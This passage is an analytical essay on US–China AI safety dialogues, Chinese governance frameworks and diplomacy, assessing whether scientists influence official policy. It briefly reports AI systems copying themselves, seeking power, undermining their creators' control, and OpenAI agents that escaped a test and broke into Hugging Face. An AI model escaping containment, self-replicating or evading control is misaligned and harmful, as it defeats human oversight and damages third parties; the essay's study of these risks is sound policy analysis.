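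Published rules have tightened too. From 1 July 2026, new regulations on overseas investment restricted companies' ability to send technical staff across borders, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The September border rules also let the authorities ban citizens from leaving for six months to three years after they return, if they committed illegal acts abroad that harmed national security or interests. Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026) quotes a Taiwanese official who said the rules gave existing practices a legal basis and gave the officials enforcing them more discretion. Taiwan's government is in dispute with Beijing, but wide discretion would worry a cautious delegate. Neither Reuters nor ABC News mentions a case arising from an unofficial dialogue.

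These controls seem meant mainly to keep technology and skilled people in China, so they are weak evidence that the state wants to script what experts say about safety. But they still affect who can attend. Officials might refuse to let a company engineer travel because she knows how a new model behaves in training, and that knowledge is also what would make her useful to a safety dialogue. The 2026 rules came too late to explain why ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent from Geneva in 2023, but they make such absences more likely.

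At least some senior academics could still travel. On 3 June 2026, eight days after Bloomberg's first report, Tsinghua published a photograph of Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin at the London meeting. Both men are famous, and their hosts were British, so their trip is weak evidence about whether a younger researcher at DeepSeek could have gone.

American entry rules are a separate obstacle, though there is little public evidence about them. In October 2025 the digital economy delegates jointly recommended that Washington make it easier for Chinese AI and semiconductor scholars to get conference visas and avoid "unjustified visa denials", but they gave no figures. The United States has also put the Beijing Academy of AI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to an organisation but does not bar its staff from entering the country. Meetings in Geneva, Singapore or London do not require an American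 visa, but a restricted employee of a Chinese company would still need Beijing's approval to attend.

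## Whether Chinese AI experts follow or shape official policy

The Chinese scientists who attend the International Dialogues on AI Safety sign public statements, which delegates to the US–China nuclear dialogue did not do. Anyone can therefore compare these statements with what Chinese officials published before and after them. Some ideas appeared first in the statements and others in official publications, but the dates alone rarely show who influenced whom.

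### Two sets of texts

The most detailed official text is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. TC260 released *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* on 9 September 2024. It released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from SESEC, Europe's standards representative in China.

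The framework is not binding, but it can lead to rules that are. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the Cyberspace Administration, China's main AI regulator, guided work on the framework. Foreign scientists rarely meet that agency's staff, so ideas from the dialogues probably had to reach the drafters through Chinese participants or published work.

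| Date | Scientists' dialogues | Chinese officials and official committees |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | | Ethical norms from Xue Lan's committee, on human control of AI |
| July 2023 | | Speech to the UN Security Council on risks "beyond human control" |
| October 2023 | Oxford: registration, audits and shutdown | Global AI Governance Initiative |
| March 2024 | Beijing: red lines | |
| September 2024 | Venice (5–8 September): safety cases and verification | Framework 1.0 (9 September) |
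| July 2025 | Shanghai: deception by AI systems | |
| September 2025 | | Framework 2.0 |
| April 2026 | London: cyberattacks and biological misuse | |
| July 2026 | | Xi Jinping's speech on AI in Shanghai |

### Four ideas compared

The scientists wrote about AI systems that copy themselves or seek power before TC260's drafters did. In March 2024, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposed that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or unduly increase its own power. Six months later, TC260's drafters listed a future risk of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources", copying itself, seeking power and "attempting to seize control from humans". The concerns are similar, but the scientists wanted a prohibition, while the drafters put the risk last in a list of ethical problems and proposed nothing specifically to address it. The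 drafters also worried that AI might become self-aware, which the scientists had not mentioned.

The scientists' wording is closest to that of Framework 1.0 on registration. At Oxford in October 2023 they recommended registering powerful models, in a statement published in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* by CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. In Beijing they asked governments to register models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds". Framework 1.0 proposed registering systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold". The scientists and the drafters could both have drawn on existing rules. The Cyberspace Administration already ran a compulsory register of AI models, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had imposed duties on the developers of the most powerful American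 ones.

Chinese officials called for a way to stop dangerous AI systems before the scientists in the dialogues did. In July 2023, three months before the first dialogue, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, lists the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). At Oxford the scientists recommended shutting down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. Framework 2.0 later suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

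Officials also called for keeping weapons knowledge out of training data before the scientists did. Framework 1.0 included a rule that developers should exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on missiles. The scientists made no such recommendation in Beijing or Venice in 2024. In their London statement of April 2026, reproduced in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they advised filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the data used to train open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The dates alone are not enough to conclude that Yoshua Bengio got the idea from Chinese regulators.

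Several of the scientists' more demanding proposals have no counterpart in Framework 1.0 or in Sheehan and Singer's account of Framework 2.0. In Beijing the scientists wanted developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted countries to meet global standards, checked by an international audit, before they could sell to world markets. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), drafted in Venice, asks developers of powerful models to submit a "safety case" before deployment, meaning a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists the system is safe. In London the scientists recommended a legal compact that would delay the release of models with dangerous hacking abilities. Officials could easily endorse human control in principle, but these measures would have slowed Chinese companies down,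 and Framework 1.0 lists prioritising the "innovative development of AI" among its principles.

### Why coming first proves little

Framework 1.0 may draw on the same technical literature as the scientists' Beijing statement, rather than on the statement itself. In March 2023 OpenAI published the results of tests on whether its GPT-4 model could copy itself and acquire resources, and the phrasing in Framework 1.0 is closer to OpenAI's than to the statement's.

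Publication dates can also give a false impression of who influenced whom. The scientists finished their Venice statement on 8 September 2024, and TC260 released Framework 1.0 the next day. Both groups wanted powerful AI systems to be registered, but TC260's drafters must have finished their text well before the scientists signed theirs.

Some experts worked on both official policy and the dialogues with foreign scientists. Xue Lan, for example, chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms and later signed statements with foreign scientists. Sheehan writes that principles from the science ministry's expert committees influenced the language of the Global AI Governance Initiative, and TC260 says it wrote Framework 1.0 to implement that initiative. The best-documented expert influence on the framework therefore came from within China and began before the scientists' dialogues.

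According to IDAIS, two staff members of CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, signed the statement from the 2025 Shanghai dialogue. They could have carried the foreign scientists' concerns back to Beijing, or they could have signed because the statement matched their ministry's existing views. Drafts of Framework 2.0 from before and after the meeting would help settle this, particularly if a distinctive phrase or mistake from the statement appeared only in the later drafts.

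Organisers have offered weaker evidence. After the Beijing dialogue, the scientists met senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The officials would probably have been polite to distinguished foreign guests even if they disagreed with them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, states that such consensus statements have "informed" later official negotiations, but that could mean only that some negotiators had read them.

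The China AI Safety and Development Association is stronger evidence that experts shape policy, because Chinese experts had campaigned for a national institute. Singer and his co-authors, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, call its creation "a significant victory" for people who had long warned of catastrophic risks. But the government also had diplomatic reasons for creating it, so the experts' advice may not have been decisive.

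### Loss of control and Xi Jinping

Framework 2.0 gave loss of control much more prominence. Its new appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

At the Shanghai dialogue less than two months earlier, signatories had warned that some AI systems already undermine their creators' efforts to control them. But the many organisations that contributed to Framework 2.0, including Alibaba and Huawei, would have had little time to rewrite it in response. Sheehan and Singer connect the new version to technical changes over the previous year, such as the spread of open-source models and the arrival of models that reason step by step before answering.

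Zheng Nanning, a Chinese AI expert, had a more direct route to the leadership, as he briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. What he told the Politburo is not public, but if he gave the same warning there, his role was somewhat like Velikhov's under Gorbachev.

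Xi spoke at the same conference in July 2026. In a DigiChina *Forum* of specialists' comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that it contained Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" of AI in particular. She was unsure whether he shared the scientists' concern about AI that pursues goals of its own. Chinese officials have also used "controllability" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published in the party's main theoretical journal the day before the speech suggested a broader wish to preserve human judgement and power.

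By then Chinese scientists had been using the phrase in joint statements for more than two years, and they may well have helped make it respectable in Beijing. But Chinese models had also become much more capable, which gave Xi a reason to worry about losing control of them even if he had never heard of the dialogues.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

After Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that the two sides had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Brookings–Tsinghua group had been discussing AI and national security for about five years by then, so this would be an obvious success for its members to claim.

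In their July 2026 podcast, neither Hass nor Edelman claimed that the talks played a direct role in the Lima agreement. Hass asked Edelman how he would answer people who doubt that anyone outside government can advance such discussions. Edelman replied that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or fifty-page studies and depend on outside experts for ideas. He did not mention Lima or any other agreement, though the question gave him a chance to. This is some evidence against a direct role, but he also values the deniability that these talks give governments, so he might have kept quiet about a success.

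Concordia AI instead says the official AI talks of May 2024 "produced" the agreement reached later that year. Its evidence is also mainly that the talks came before the agreement. Geopolitechs found no concrete result from the May talks, and Hass thought they went badly.

Official diplomacy is a simpler explanation for much of what happened. The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly asked China and Russia to make a similar commitment, and China agreed to one that November. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks may have helped Chinese officials understand the request, but no public document or participant's account shows that they did.

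The commitment was also easy to make, since neither president wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. It did not cover how much AI could be used to detect an attack or recommend a response. Sun Chenghao, who works at the Tsinghua centre that runs the talks, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on detailed controls and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

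### From Beijing to Shenzhen in 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 and agreed with Xi to start an official dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said its purpose would be to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals, and that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. Trump sounded less committed, telling Fox News that it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor.

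A month earlier in London, the scientists had urged the United States and China to treat AI-enabled attacks by non-state actors as a common threat. Bessent explained his own concern by pointing to Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic, and he expected similar advances from OpenAI and Google. The scientists were probably reacting to the same progress, so the shared concern is weak evidence that they influenced him.

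The official dialogue did not start on Bessent's schedule. As of 3 September, the two governments had not held official AI talks for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Xiao suggested that they begin by naming emergency contacts for AI incidents. In May, she had already proposed a way to communicate about incidents, as had Cai Cuihong of Fudan University.

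After Trump and Xi met again later in September, the US announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. No other official step followed an expert's proposal so quickly. But governments have set up hotlines for dangerous technologies since the 1960s, and the need for one had become obvious in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xiao writes that an open-source Chinese model helped contain the intrusion.

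The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but did not describe any. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Xi had used the same phrase in his July speech, and WAIC's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) used almost identical words. The repetition is good evidence that this is China's official position and suggests that Xi made no new concession in Shenzhen.

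Bessent went further than either account, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. If he described it correctly, it went far beyond the Lima commitment, because armies could use AI in far more decisions than those about nuclear weapons. But without a text, nobody outside the talks can tell which decisions the leaders meant, or whether Xi thought he had agreed to anything beyond the phrase in China's account.

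### What critics suspect

The suspicion that China uses safety talks to get American chip controls lifted fits its officials much better than its scientists. There is good evidence that the officials link the two subjects. At the official talks of May 2024, they protested against American "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Framework 1.0 treats foreign export restrictions as an AI safety risk because they could disrupt the supply of chips and software. None of the scientists' statements from Beijing, Venice or London includes a request to lift the controls.

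Others argue that China wants the prestige of appearing responsible. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in DigiChina's collection that Chinese leaders had more reason to show concern about safety once their models could compete for foreign customers. She left open whether their change of tone was "strategic or opportunistic". In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described the new Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. A government can want prestige and also fear accidents, so these arguments do not show that the concern is insincere, but they make a speech at an international conference weaker evidence of it than a domestic rule that requires China to give something up.

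Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, note complaints that the United States has to make concessions before China will talk. They cite Republicans on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The complaint has some force, since China suspended official nuclear talks in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. It applies less to unofficial meetings, which require far less from Washington.

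Trump's remark about competitors raises a further worry, that Chinese experts might persuade American developers to slow down while Chinese companies catch up. The London statement is evidence against this. Its signatories thought delays were especially important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. Chinese companies depend heavily on such models, so Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were endorsing a restriction that would seriously hurt their own country's industry. However, they gave up little by signing the statement, which bound no company.

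Chinese experts have the opposite fear. Cai has warned that "AI security" should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. She also said China would not accept rules about risk that the United States wrote alone.

### What the talks could give away

Guest and Williams examine two ways unofficial talks could harm a participant's country. One is that participants might help a rival build more dangerous systems, because some safety methods also make AI more useful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it easier to steer, and so better at whatever its owner wants, including military work. Research on how models work internally has also helped other researchers build models that can handle longer texts.

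The other danger is that a participant might reveal how advanced a country's AI is, either deliberately to build trust or accidentally while describing which research his company is paying for. A rival could then prepare a defence or attack a weakness. Such leaks might also speed up a race to build better AI, but this is less clear. Guest and Williams compare two formal models of such races, one in which more disclosure makes the race more dangerous and another in which it does so only when a small lead is likely to decide the winner.

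Guest and Williams recommend lower-risk subjects, such as lessons from national regulation, ways to run outside audits, and methods for detecting when a system behaves abnormally. This resembles the American laboratories' exchange with China in the 1990s, when officials approved each topic in advance. They do not address espionage against people who travel to the meetings.

### Replies from researchers and organisers

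Sheehan and Singer's best answer to the charge of propaganda is that China has been using the framework at home. Four months after TC260 released Framework 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Regulators have since put into effect some of those standards, which cover labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. The Cyberspace Administration also launched Framework 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, although waiting a week for the UN General Assembly would have given it a larger foreign audience.

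This evidence shows that officials take the framework seriously as a source of standards, but labelling AI-generated text is far from preventing loss of control. Sheehan and Singer acknowledge that China still gives more weight to development than to risk, both in practice and in rhetoric. Singer also organises unofficial US–China talks on AI, so he has a professional interest in their reputation.

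Sheehan makes a modest case for dialogue. He expects the most important safety measures to be those each country takes for its own reasons. He thinks the two governments are unlikely to exchange promises, but they can warn each other about new dangers and compare ways of testing models. If he is right, the benefit of dialogue is limited, but an insincere Chinese promise would also do American participants little harm, because they would not be relying on it.

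Edelman argues that unofficial talks can supply better ideas than official ones but can never claim more access. Concordia AI, which took part in the Shanghai dialogue, is similarly modest about the influence of Chinese experts. Such limited claims are more credible but harder to test. Edelman also says he has heard from Beijing that the technology is moving too fast for government to keep up, an admission he thinks is important. His account would be more persuasive if he had named the speakers or said how senior they were.

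### Xiao Qian's case for dialogue

In her September article, Xiao, a regular Chinese participant, proposes starting with attacks by non-state actors, where she thinks the two countries' interests overlap most. She says they could agree on which infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyberattacks. She also suggests a joint working group on testing and incident reporting to address failures in advanced systems. She thinks child protection and employment might be the least sensitive subjects.

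She also warns that one country could mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate before anyone had worked out what happened. This technical and military problem would exist whatever Beijing's reasons for wanting to discuss it.

Parts of the article clearly suit her government. She asks both countries to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks, and most of these have come from Washington. If Washington agreed, China would have a reason to always have talks scheduled. Her request may still be good advice, since the official talks of 2024 produced little while the two sides were arguing about export controls.

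Xiao also criticises Beijing, writing that it has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue and has therefore let the United States shape much of the discussion. The criticism is mild and concerns tactics, so it probably carried little risk, but an official spokesperson would be unlikely to volunteer it to foreign readers.

She wants researchers to be able to join such discussions without fearing that future travel will become more difficult. She does not say, perhaps deliberately, which government she has in mind. She could mean visa restrictions or China's tighter exit controls, which had come into force that same month.

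### Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* presents the scientists' dialogues as a modern Pugwash and credits the original with influencing several treaties, including those on anti-ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Pugwash's influence is only probable even on missile defence, so it is a poor reason to expect the AI dialogues to succeed.

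AI experts can publish far more than weapons scientists could. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control". Tsinghua then published a Chinese translation. Foreigners who meet these men can therefore compare what they hear with a published text, which was rarely possible at the nuclear talks.

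Companies also hold much of the important knowledge. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, signed the Beijing statement, and a co-founder of Stepfun, another developer, signed the Shanghai one. Nobody outside the state could have given a comparable account of China's warheads. But company experts have commercial reasons to be discreet, and Beijing can now stop many of them from travelling.

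The biggest difference is that outsiders can test many Chinese models themselves. American seismologists needed Soviet permission to put instruments near the test site in Kazakhstan, but a researcher in London can download an open-weight Chinese model and measure whether it helps with a cyberattack. Such testing may become harder. Schaefer thinks the rising cost of training gives Chinese companies more reason to keep their best models closed, and Arcesati mentions press reports that Beijing might restrict access to open ones. Outsiders also cannot test models that a company has not released.

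Leaders' intentions are as hard to discover as they were in the nuclear talks. Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, and Sheehan and Singer cannot tell how the party ranks them. Chinese scientists may not know the leaders' priorities either, just as China's nuclear experts apparently did not foresee the expansion of the arsenal. If Xi had to choose between delaying a dangerous model and catching up with the United States, the scientists who signed the London statement might not learn of his decision before everyone else did.
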